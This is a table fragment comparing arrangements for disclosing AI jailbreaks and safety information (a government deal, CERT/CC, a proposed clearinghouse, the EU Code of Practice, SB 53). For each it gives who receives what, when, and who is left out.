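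| Anthropic's arrangement with the US government | Officials receive access to models and safeguards, and news of serious jailbreaks | Before release for major new models, quickly for jailbreaks | Other governments, and competitors unless officials tell them |
| CERT/CC, with FLARE-AI | Affected companies receive the flaw, then the public receives an advisory | Usually within a few months for the public | Users of developers that don't respond |
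| Proposed clearinghouse | Affected developers and governments receive the jailbreak, and perhaps training data | All at the same time, then the public after an embargo | Developers that refuse to join, and people relying on downloaded models |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office receives full reports, and the public receives summaries | Around a model's release | Competitors that need technical details |
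| SB 53 | The public receives frameworks and reports, with redactions | By the time a new model is released | Competitors that need technical details |
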